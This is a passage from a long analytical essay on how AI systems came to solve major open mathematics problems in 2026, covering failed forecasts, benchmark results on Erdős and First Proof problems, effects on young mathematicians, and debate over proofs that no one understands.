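| The Riemann hypothesis turns out to be true | 92% | Yes | 0.006 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem (given in November 2025) | 38% | Yes, if staff carrying ideas between agents doesn't disqualify it | 0.38 |
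| Somebody proves the Riemann hypothesis within ten years (Litt) | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |

The good scores are weak evidence of how well people understood AI. The first forecast gave a low number for a short period, which is nearly always right. The second was right only because a mathematician at a rival company reached the result first. The third was about whether the hypothesis is true, which most mathematicians had long believed.

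The 38% forecast is more revealing, because 230 people contributed to it. It scored worse than a forecast of 50% would have. About a year earlier it had been 40%, so the forecasters became slightly less confident in AI during the year it reached gold standard at the Olympiad.

Correctly predicting that a problem will not be solved this year also improves a forecaster's score very little. Suppose one person gives a famous problem a 1% chance of being solved each year and another gives it 10%. In each year without a proof, the first person's squared-error penalty is only about 0.01 smaller. In the year of the proof, the first person's penalty is 0.98 and the second's is 0.81. The second person therefore has the lower total penalty unless more than 17 years pass before the proof.

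The November 2025 forecasts also let us estimate how surprising 2026 was as a whole. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, the median dates were May 2052 for the Yang-Mills problem, September 2072 for P versus NP and September 2031 for the next Millennium problem to be solved. These dates are consistent because, with six open problems, the first solution should come much sooner than a typical one. At constant rates, a median of September 2031 means about a 12% chance per year that some Millennium problem is solved. If the problems were independent, the chance of two or more solutions within a year of these forecasts was about 1 in 150.

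However, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were not independent, because a system that can solve one famous problem is more likely to solve another. AI systems settled both, less than eleven weeks apart. People could have made a reasonable forecast for each problem and still been badly wrong about how likely the solutions were to come close together. Because the outcomes were linked, we should count the two failed forecasts as closer to one mistake than two.

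A few people did expect a proof soon. One commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. But winners of such bets are more likely to mention them than losers are.

### Why were so many forecasts too late?

Many of the forecasts were close to the rate at which mathematicians have solved conjectures without AI. Litt's 15% over ten years is about 1.6% a year at a constant rate, and a median of 2059 is about 2% a year. Hisano and Sornette's rate for past conjectures was 1% a year. When Epoch AI asked Litt whether progress in AI had changed his estimate, he said it hadn't changed much, because AI didn't help with the main obstacles to solving major problems. The forecast in effect already included Premise B, that what is slow for people will be slow for AI.

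Litt also said that a complete proof has usually followed fairly quickly once somebody has had the last big idea that a major problem needs. A problem can therefore look as hopeless a year before its solution as it did thirty years before, so a lack of visible progress is a poor guide to when it will be solved.

Forecasters also treated the weaknesses of existing systems as if they would last. Litt listed several when he explained his doubts:

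- No AI system could do a task that takes a person six months.
- To learn a new kind of mathematical object properly, as people do by playing with it, a system needed expensive retraining.
- When he asked AI systems for ideas on open problems, the answers were almost always nonsense.

He didn't claim that these weaknesses were permanent, and said he wouldn't be surprised to see good research from AI once it could handle six-month software projects. But he gave AI almost no chance of solving a Millennium problem within ten years, even though his list of weaknesses could well be out of date by then.

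Häggström recalls that in September 2024 the AI commentator Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the Riemann hypothesis. In February 2026 the Fields medalist Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite safe" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The Computational Complexity blogger who quoted Hairer didn't disagree, but warned that the state of the art could change quickly. Only a few months earlier, the blogger would have said that AI had never proved a new theorem.

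As late as August 2026, The Decoder said the six remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. There was good evidence for this at the time, because OpenAI's newest model had failed on them. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought more computing power might be enough to solve them. OpenAI announced its proof for Navier-Stokes, one of the six problems, on 8 September.

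Borcherds had warned against this kind of inference in his interview with Epoch AI. Decades ago, strong chess players told him that computers would never understand certain things about the game and would soon stop improving, but the programs kept getting better. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster also drew the comparison with chess after the Navier-Stokes announcement, calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But Simon and Newell also expected steady improvement, and they saw very little for decades. The chess story is a good reason not to rule out rapid progress, but we can't use it to predict when that progress will come.

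Another cause was that the forecasts assumed ordinary amounts of effort. Tao said that a Manhattan Project could speed things up a great deal. Litt said that many open problems mainly lacked attention, and that a large government effort would almost certainly solve one about a symmetry group called M23. He didn't extend this to the Riemann hypothesis, which he thought needed new ideas. Both men had therefore recognized that greater effort could make their dates too late. Within two years of Tao's interview, OpenAI was running 10,000 agents on the Millennium problems.

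Finally, people were slow to update their forecasts. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that they shouldn't be sure of such things anymore, because AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. That result and the Navier-Stokes proof were public by the time Metaculus's median forecast was 2035. The median had moved perhaps ten years earlier since July, a large change by the site's standards, but it was still about nine years too late.

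AI systems were no better at this. Mowshowitz describes a forecast by Claude about whether an effort like Alpöge's could prove the hypothesis within 40 days. Claude put the chance at 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. When Claude later reviewed its mistakes, it said the biggest was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about such a specific effort and period unless something has happened. OpenAI's staff had drawn the right conclusion from similar evidence when they acted on the rumor about two Millennium problems.

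### How expectations moved afterwards

Soon after the Riemann proof, the implied chance on the real-money market Kalshi that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. A year earlier, the median Metaculus forecast for its resolution had been 2072.

Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he thought 5% had been too low. He had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028, and he thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. He objected most clearly to the 16% chance of a verified solution before 2027, which was then 37 days away.

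The prices for the two nearest dates also imply that traders thought a solution was more than three times as likely per day in the next five weeks as in the year after. A 16% chance in 37 days corresponds to a rate of about 1.7 solutions a year, but for the chance to reach only 50% by the end of 2027, the rate has to drop to about 0.5 a year for the rest of the period. This drop would be strange in a forecast of ordinary research, but it would make sense if traders suspected that somebody already had an unpublished proof. There were rumors of secret results at the time.

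Early-career mathematicians had begun to change their plans before any of this. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that if an AI system ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". By the autumn of 2026, jobs were already a serious problem for many younger mathematicians. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions.

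*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents said their probability of staying in academic mathematics had gone down "over the last couple of months", while 9% said it had gone up. About 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated, while 76% expected more difficulty getting a tenured post and 7% expected less.

Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialize in "proof digestion", working out what an AI proof does and explaining it to others. DeepTech reports that more than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that. Some doubted that anyone would pay for this work, or thought AI might soon do it too. About 17% of respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, which DeepTech attributes mostly to a fear of falling behind.

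The survey has limits as a measure of expectations. It began as a questionnaire for a single department and then spread, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying records only the direction of the change, so a drop from 90% to 89% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. Nearly everyone replied before both OpenAI's release of 6 October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

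## Is a problem that is hard for people also hard for AI?

Premise B, that what is slow for mathematicians will be slow for AI, combines a claim about time with a claim about order. The solutions of 2026 came far too quickly for the claim about time to be true. But the order may still hold, with the problems that are hardest for people also being hardest for AI, even if AI solves them faster. To test this, we need to know which problems AI systems failed to solve as well as which ones they solved.

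"Successes are announced and failures are not," Tao said in a 2026 lecture quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Volunteers keep a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, but it doesn't give the number of problems people attempted (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) searched the mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and found 717 records of named open problems in papers whose authors disclosed substantial help from AI. The papers' authors described 510 of these (71%) as fully resolved. That isn't a success rate, because people seldom write a paper about a problem on which AI made no progress.

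### Runs over whole lists

Bloom's website of Erdős problems gave AI companies a ready-made list to work through. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemini model on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) described another DeepMind team's agent, which writes its proofs in Lean. The team tested it on Erdős problems that already had a Lean statement and on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. That summer, Bloom picked 68 open Erdős conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports how many problems OpenAI's model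 tried for the company's October release.

| Run | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Erdős problems, January | 700 | 4, plus 9 with forgotten solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind's Lean agent on Erdős problems, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| The same agent on integer-sequence conjectures, May | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's selection, September | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's release, October | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them in full | 9.3% |

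DeepMind's Lean agent had a success rate three and a half times as high on the integer-sequence conjectures as on the Erdős problems. The true gap may be wider, since Adamczewski and Bloom count only four Erdős problems that the agent unambiguously resolved. They describe the integer-sequence conjectures as "of uncertain mathematical significance", and presumably few people had worked on them. So in this comparison, the problems that people had worked on more were also harder for the agent.

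The October release suggests the opposite. Leech and colleagues report that it includes results on 90 of the 500 problems on a list of the most important open problems in mathematics. If all 500 were among the 4,000 that the model tried, it had results on 18% of them and on 8% of the rest. So importance didn't make a problem harder for the model. But importance isn't the same as difficulty, AI systems compiled the list, and OpenAI may have tried harder on famous problems.

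### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

Bloom chose his 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. He picked only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber. Each model had a budget of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture, no internet access, and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Models had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the conjectures.

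Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts with larger budgets. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one out of three each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others, as Adamczewski and Bloom report. That makes 14 successes in 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had the same 7% chance, the model would almost certainly have solved at least one of those 56 conjectures, so some problems were much harder for it than others.

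Bloom correctly judged that the 68 conjectures he chose were hard for the AI systems of August, but a newer model or a different method then solved some of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17, a quarter of the list, had been solved by 29 October, less than three months after he chose them. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release. At 1% a year, the rate Hisano and Sornette fitted to past conjectures, a list of 68 would yield about one solution every eighteen months.

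### Problems with a known cost in human time

The First Proof project has a better measure of human difficulty, because its contributors have already solved the problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which the contributors wrote down how hard each problem was before testing began. The organizers then gave ten problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three "harnesses", programs from academic teams that call such models many times. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 answers, of which 17 passed. Seven problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The contributors had stated the difficulty of seven of the ten problems as an amount of time.

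| Problem | Human time | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |
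| Paper Möbius bands | About four years, off and on, for an earlier version | 3 of 4 |

How long a problem took people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth of MIT had needed the equivalent of three or four full days for the problem in metric geometry, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a published theorem that exactly matched what it had to prove, but no such theorem exists. Two systems gave essentially flawless proofs for the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians four to five months.

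The problem about Möbius bands shows why the time people have spent on a topic can be a misleading guide to how hard it is for AI. Richard Schwartz of Brown University spent years finding the idea that proved a closely related conjecture, but by 2026 his proof was published and available to everyone. Three AI systems solved the new version by adapting his proof, mostly without giving him proper credit. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew the proof could do the same fairly quickly.

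The results on these seven problems are only weak evidence against a link between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, because the problems are few and cover a narrow range. Every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which left out the problems hardest for people. The organizers had also first tried the problems on weaker models, which solved none, so the problems easiest for AI were left out too. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, even though it matters a lot in the general population.

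None of the three unsolved problems needed decades of progress. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a newer system fully solved nine of the ten, including Guth's, though models judged its answers and the human solutions were public by then. A cleaner test in October used ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and at least one system solved each problem.

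### Did ratings, prizes or age predict success?

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems was designed partly to answer this question. It had 50 unsolved problems by the end of July 2026, and experts placed each in one of four tiers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines them by who would care about a solution:

- **Moderately Interesting:** at least two independent teams have worked on the problem, but no large research program treats it as a priority.
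- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as a typical piece of work.
- **Major Advance:** the typical person in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note.
- **Breakthrough:** the typical mathematician in any field would want to know.

The tiers reflect importance more than difficulty, and the benchmark isn't well suited to measuring success rates. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for individual systems. It also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so a system may fail because no such solution exists.

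Ratings can also change after AI solves a problem. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first problem that AI solved, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson that was rated Moderately Interesting. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough, according to the *FrontierMath* change log. That decision may well have been correct, but if experts lower a problem's rating whenever AI solves it, low ratings will appear to predict AI success even if the original ratings did not.

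It can also be unclear whether people or AI solved a problem. In August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half the places. A day earlier, it had credited people with solving the problem about the group M23, although one of them said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

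Erdős rated the difficulty of his own problems by offering prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Bloom's 68 conjectures include many with large prizes and many with none, and he left out some open problems with large prizes. So he evidently didn't treat prize size as a reliable guide. Comparing the prizes for the 17 solved conjectures with those for the other 51 would be an easy way to test Erdős's judgment.

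Older problems don't seem to be harder for AI. Of the 329 open problems that Jin and colleagues could date, 92 were from before 2000. Among the six Millennium Prize Problems that were open at the start of 2026, AI settled the two oldest, the Riemann hypothesis and Navier-Stokes. If age made no difference, there was a one in 15 chance that the two settled would be the two oldest, so this is at most a hint that older problems are easier for AI.

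### Why the two kinds of difficulty come apart

AI systems are trained on text from many fields, while most mathematicians know only a few fields well. Bloom wrote in his commentary for Epoch AI that specialization has left many gaps between known ideas, and that AI has been very good at filling them. OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory on the unit distance conjecture, which nobody had successfully done before. A problem like this can be hard for specialists in either field but much easier for a system trained on both.

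An AI system that has read widely can still miss a useful connection. One First Proof problem is to find the probabilities p for which a weighted sum of yes-or-no random events, each with probability p, reaches its average with probability at least p. The contributors' main insight was to connect this to an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sums of numbers. They thought spotting the connection required wide knowledge, which should have suited AI, but the referees noted that three of the four systems missed it. One of those three still passed, by proving different cases in a new way.

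AI also makes it quicker to try an idea that will probably fail. Litt told Epoch AI that even an obvious first attempt at a construction can take him several days, which he may not want to spend on an idle question. Many conjectures could be open only because nobody thought they were worth a week of work. Bloom says that many of the first Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and that small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. People may also spend their time trying to prove a conjecture that is false. Most mathematicians believed the unit distance conjecture, so they had little reason to search for a counterexample.

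Length and tedium are much greater obstacles for people than for AI. The referees found that one First Proof answer included proofs of statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove. In July 2026, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, predicted in a commentary for Epoch AI that any AI breakthroughs in the next year would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came four months later, is neither short nor a counterexample. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues.

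Finally, automatic checking lets a system find its own mistakes immediately. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that a basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, could solve the same Erdős problems as their best agent, though it cost more on the hardest ones. A language model acting as a critic can also help. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the First Proof harnesses, reports that some problems seemed to need several rounds of criticism before the system reached its final solution.

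Conversely, AI can struggle with a problem that people have never tried. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that invents conjectures and used it to make 100 new problems, some from existing open ones. These problems were challenging for automated provers. However, the system discards any conjecture that its own agents settle along the way, which selects for problems that are hard for AI.

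### What could keep them together?

Some obstacles are the same for any prover, human or machine. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that one common kind of argument can't settle P versus NP. They considered programs with access to an "oracle", a device that answers certain questions in a single step. Many standard arguments about programs work no matter what the oracle is. But P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so an argument that works for all of them can't prove either answer.

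Such a barrier rules out only certain methods, and a machine might find a different method sooner than people do. Aaronson's fears about the permanent and the determinant, for example, proved too pessimistic.

A missing concept could be a more serious obstacle. If a problem needs a theory that nobody has developed, AI won't find it by reading widely, and a million attempts to recombine existing ideas may all fail. Such problems would be hard for both people and AI, at least until AI can develop such theories itself. In July, Epoch AI thought that even the most impressive AI results had only applied known techniques.

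AI systems also learn from what people have written, including which problems people consider hopeless. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős problem 728, noticed that the model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word their prompts so that the problem seemed easier than it was. In this case, part of the difficulty for the model came from the problem's reputation, and rewording the prompt could remove that part.

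The First Proof referees saw that the AI answers often handled the routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, claiming that it followed from "standard arguments". The systems often failed at the step that people would also find hardest.

### Did AI pick off the problems that suited it?

AI has solved only some of the many famous open problems. A skeptic can therefore say that those few happened to suit AI and don't show general ability. For example, it would be misleading to judge OpenAI's agents by the one Millennium problem they solved in September and ignore the other five they tried.

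The weakness of this objection is that people can raise it after any success. Litt told Epoch AI that looking at a finished proof may be the best way to judge how hard a problem was, but that this is dangerous because people can always decide afterwards that the problem wasn't so hard.

According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky replied that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of danger more often than any other problem. A success is more informative when the problem was named in advance. Suppose AI can solve either one in six famous problems or five in six, and which ones it can solve has nothing to do with their fame. If we learn only that it solved at least one of six, this favors the stronger case by 1.5 to 1, because it has a 67% chance of happening in the weaker case and is almost certain in the stronger one. If we choose one problem beforehand and AI solves it, this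 favors the stronger case by 5 to 1.

Yudkowsky is probably right that the Riemann hypothesis was a common choice, though he didn't cite a count of which problems people had named. Sutherland treated it as a common choice in a 2024 remark about mathematicians' jobs. But it is only one problem, and a mathematician with an unusual talent for working with AI chose the approach.

Bloom's 68 conjectures are a better test, because he named all of them in advance and chose them for difficulty, not for how well they suited AI. A quarter of the list was solved within three months, which is more than we would expect if AI could solve only a few lucky cases, but much less than we would expect if it could already solve any precisely stated problem. The skeptic is therefore right that AI can solve some hard problems and not others, but wrong if they claim that its successes are rare accidents.

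The order in which AI systems solved problems in 2026 also somewhat supports the idea that human and machine difficulty are related. They solved mostly obscure Erdős problems in the winter, a famous one in May, a Millennium problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. A mathematician would have predicted roughly this order, but the whole sequence took less than a year.

### Will AI's abilities stay uneven?

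Litt thinks a model is a bit like an individual mathematician, who is good at some problems and bad at others for no deep reason. People have many different approaches, so a problem that one person can't solve may be easy for another. When Epoch AI interviewed him, there were only three or four strong models, and they tended to solve the same problems.

The First Proof results from June fit this description. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model. It produced passing solutions to the same five problems as that model did alone, so the extra computing didn't broaden what the model could do, though it raised the cost from $117 to $4,799. ProofCouncil also mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but it called models from Google and Anthropic too, and it produced passing solutions to two problems that no other system solved.

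Litt also expected AI to be uneven across fields. He thought the models were weak in algebraic geometry and number theory, where they mostly looked for a result in the literature and added one or two steps, and better where they could test ideas by writing code. Jin and colleagues found that 13% of papers in metric geometry disclosed substantial mathematical help from AI, compared with 2% in numerical analysis. They caution that the difference could reflect customs and early adopters as well as AI's ability.

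AI's weak spots can change quickly, however. Within about a year of Litt's interview, AI had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in number theory. In his July commentary for Epoch AI, Litt predicted that AI would solve a batch of "easy" problems over the next months and years, perhaps with some harder ones, and that a lull would follow. This could still happen if the problems left after that batch need new concepts. But a lull would look the same if further solutions only required the next model, which is what Bloom expected when he predicted batches of solutions with long gaps between them.

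### What about fields without checkable answers?

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. His reasoning is plausible. With a reliable test, a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes, and developers can reward a model in training for each answer that passes.

Neither works as well without a reliable test, even within mathematics. In October, First Proof's referees scored correctness, exposition and the treatment of earlier work separately. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its answers had adequate citations. ProofCouncil solved nine, yet a third of its answers received negative average scores, and First Proof describes the exposition as generally weak. The clarity of an explanation depends on the reader, and no program can check it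 the way Lean checks a proof. The citations were substantially better than in earlier rounds, so AI can improve at such things too, but exposition and citations have lagged behind correctness.

Checking proofs also takes more work in some parts of mathematics than in others. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

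How far the results carry over to other fields probably depends on how quickly and easily people can detect wrong answers. Software is the closest to mathematics, since tests can run in seconds, although passing them proves much less than a Lean check does. Drug trials also give fairly clear results, but they can take years and only a few candidates reach them, so thousands of parallel attempts help little at that stage. People may still disagree decades later about whether a new law worked as intended.

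## Is solving a famous problem the same as making a deep discovery?

Premise G is that famous problems are a fair gauge of the rest of research mathematics. Mathematicians had good reason to believe this, because people have often had to develop new theory to solve a famous problem. If AI can solve such problems without developing new theory, its successes in 2026 are weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics than the same successes by people would have been.

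### Why mathematicians valued hard problems

Fermat's last theorem is the standard example. Hilbert correctly thought that proving it would require entirely new methods. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) notes that Wiles won the Abel Prize in 2016 for the tools he developed as well as for the proof. Those tools linked modular forms to a large class of elliptic curves, which are given by cubic equations such as y² = x³ − x.

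The link mattered far more than the theorem about aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, which has few uses. By 2001 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor had extended it to every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. Number theorists are still extending it. On 20 November 2026, the day of the Riemann announcement, Persiflage had a post about the same kind of link for certain four-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves.

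A proof of a famous conjecture was therefore a good sign that somebody had understood something new. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding. The worry in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) is that the proxy loses its value once machines can produce proofs without that understanding.

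Solving a famous problem was never a perfect proxy for making a deep discovery. Weil's proof of the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields relied on deep algebraic geometry and led to decades of new theory, but in 1969 Stepanov reproved an important case by elementary means. Depth therefore depends partly on the proof, so nobody can judge it from the statement alone.

### Four separate achievements

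"Solving a problem" can involve up to four achievements, and some are much easier to recognize than others.

| Achievement | Example | How people can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a statement | The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof | A person or program checks the proof |
| Finding a method | Stepanov's use of zeros with high multiplicity | Others use it to prove something else |
| Building a theory | The links between elliptic curves and modular forms | Others adopt its concepts for problems it wasn't designed for |
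| Choosing a question | Riemann's conjecture of 1859 | Work on it leads to other discoveries |

Any of these can happen without the others. The proof about Pythagorean triples settled its question without any new theory. Shinichi Mochizuki did roughly the opposite in 2012, when he posted four papers in which he developed an elaborate theory and claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a famous statement about sums of whole numbers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in the proof, that a journal published the papers in 2021, and that mathematicians in general have not accepted the proof.

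Only the first achievement can be tested quickly. A theory is not correct or incorrect in the way a proof is. Physics World describes a good theory as one that turns up naturally in many branches of mathematics, and it can take years to see whether a theory does. We should therefore expect AI's record to look strongest on settling statements, even if AI is equally good at all four.

### What did the Riemann proof achieve?

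It settled the statement, which is useful even if nobody understands the proof. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". They can now drop that condition.

The announced proof also contains a new method, which specialists could describe within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online guide, locates nearly all the difficulty in one estimate. The estimate shows that a certain weighted sum over primes never rises far above its expected value, at least over long stretches. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sum too far above that value, so no such zero exists. The symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left of the line.

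Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, obtains the estimate by bounding a volume from above and below. Let R be the amount by which the weighted sum up to x exceeds its expected value, and let m be the number of theta lifts in the chain. Leaving out many details, the logarithm of the volume, divided by the number of dimensions, lies between

A − E and A − mR + E

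where A is the same in both bounds and E is an error. The lower bound can't exceed the upper one, so R is at most 2E/m. To prove the Riemann hypothesis this way, R has to be at most about 1/√x, and E can be kept below any small power of x. The chain therefore needs about √x lifts, which explains the length that astonished Alpöge.

The general pattern of comparing an upper bound from analysis with a lower bound from arithmetic is old. Gelfond used it to prove that e^π is transcendental. The new part is using a long chain of theta lifts to make the upper bound strong enough.

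The method has already passed the test in the table. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, Liu and the startup AxiomMath independently released papers that extend it to the zeta functions of many larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Liu credits Codex and Claude with help on the written proof, including some of the reasoning, so this doesn't show that people had absorbed the method unaided.

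There is less sign of a new theory. Theta lifts, automorphic forms and the other main ingredients are decades old, and Liu's version takes every result it doesn't prove from existing literature. Riemann posed the main question, though Claude made some important smaller choices, such as the length of the chain.

### Can anyone read it?

Alpöge generated a written version of the proof that ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He wrote in his note that it would be inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'" (slang for low-quality AI output), so he released only the Lean code. He promised to write the proof up properly and expected others to simplify it greatly.

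| Date in November 2026 | Version | Length | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17 million lines | Too long to read |
| 22 | Guide by Rubinstein, written with three AI systems | 265 pages | Covers only the zeta function and rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| 25 | Lean code by Sernau and colleagues | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Still code |
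| About 30 | Liu's written proof | Nearly 700 pages | No machine check of the text itself |

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as still saying on 24 November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within about a week, Liu had written out a full argument in ordinary mathematical language. It is roughly five times as long as the two papers that proved Fermat's last theorem, so few people can have read it closely yet. Fukui wrote in November that acceptance by mathematicians who had read and absorbed the argument had "not yet happened". Many mathematicians do want an explanation, though. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

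It isn't clear how much simpler the proof will get. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who used to research the zeta function, followed the Lean version after the big cut of 25 November. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026), he reported that contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the number of statements the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He concluded that a bigger step was needed, and he still didn't find the proof elegant.

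Two days is far too short to show that the proof can't be simplified. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula in terms of roots solves fifth-degree equations, and his argument had a gap. Most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824.

### Does a proof count as progress if nobody understands it?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof. In principle, a reader can check such a proof without trusting anyone and learn why the theorem is true. Someone who can't follow the code gets neither benefit from a Lean certificate. Brian Conrad, one of the four mathematicians who extended Wiles's work, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand, as Persiflage quotes from the New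 York Times.

The Decoder reports that Gowers fears the "possible destruction of mathematical culture". If fewer people spend years becoming experts, the mathematical literature could grow enormously within a decade or two while no community of people understands it.

Something similar has happened on a small scale without AI. Early in his career, William Thurston quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. He explained the ideas behind them poorly, and other mathematicians left the subject. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* retells this story from his 1994 essay, in which he concluded that people want "personal understanding" more than answers.

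Persiflage also tells students that understanding is the goal, but disagrees with Conrad about what that implies. Persiflage argues that throwing the proof away would have helped nobody, and that now that it exists, "the work on RH can begin."

There is also good evidence that people can learn from machine proofs. In spring 2026 Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. The model dropped the usual probabilistic approach and found a proof of less than a page. Jared Lichtman of Stanford said it belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. A week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder. Daniel Lowengrub, who worked through the AI proof about the permanent and the determinant, was surprised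 by how beautiful it was.

Litt makes the optimistic case with a thought experiment based on Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of all possible books. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain the answer to any question. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work, because they would still have to understand what they found.

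Much depends on the guides, because a library without them would be close to what Gowers fears. The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire raises a different objection that applies even with perfect guides. He asks whether authors would want to keep writing if a librarian could instantly finish every story they began. Litt's argument shows that there would still be something to learn, but learning mathematics is no substitute for creating it, which is what Hampshire wanted to do.

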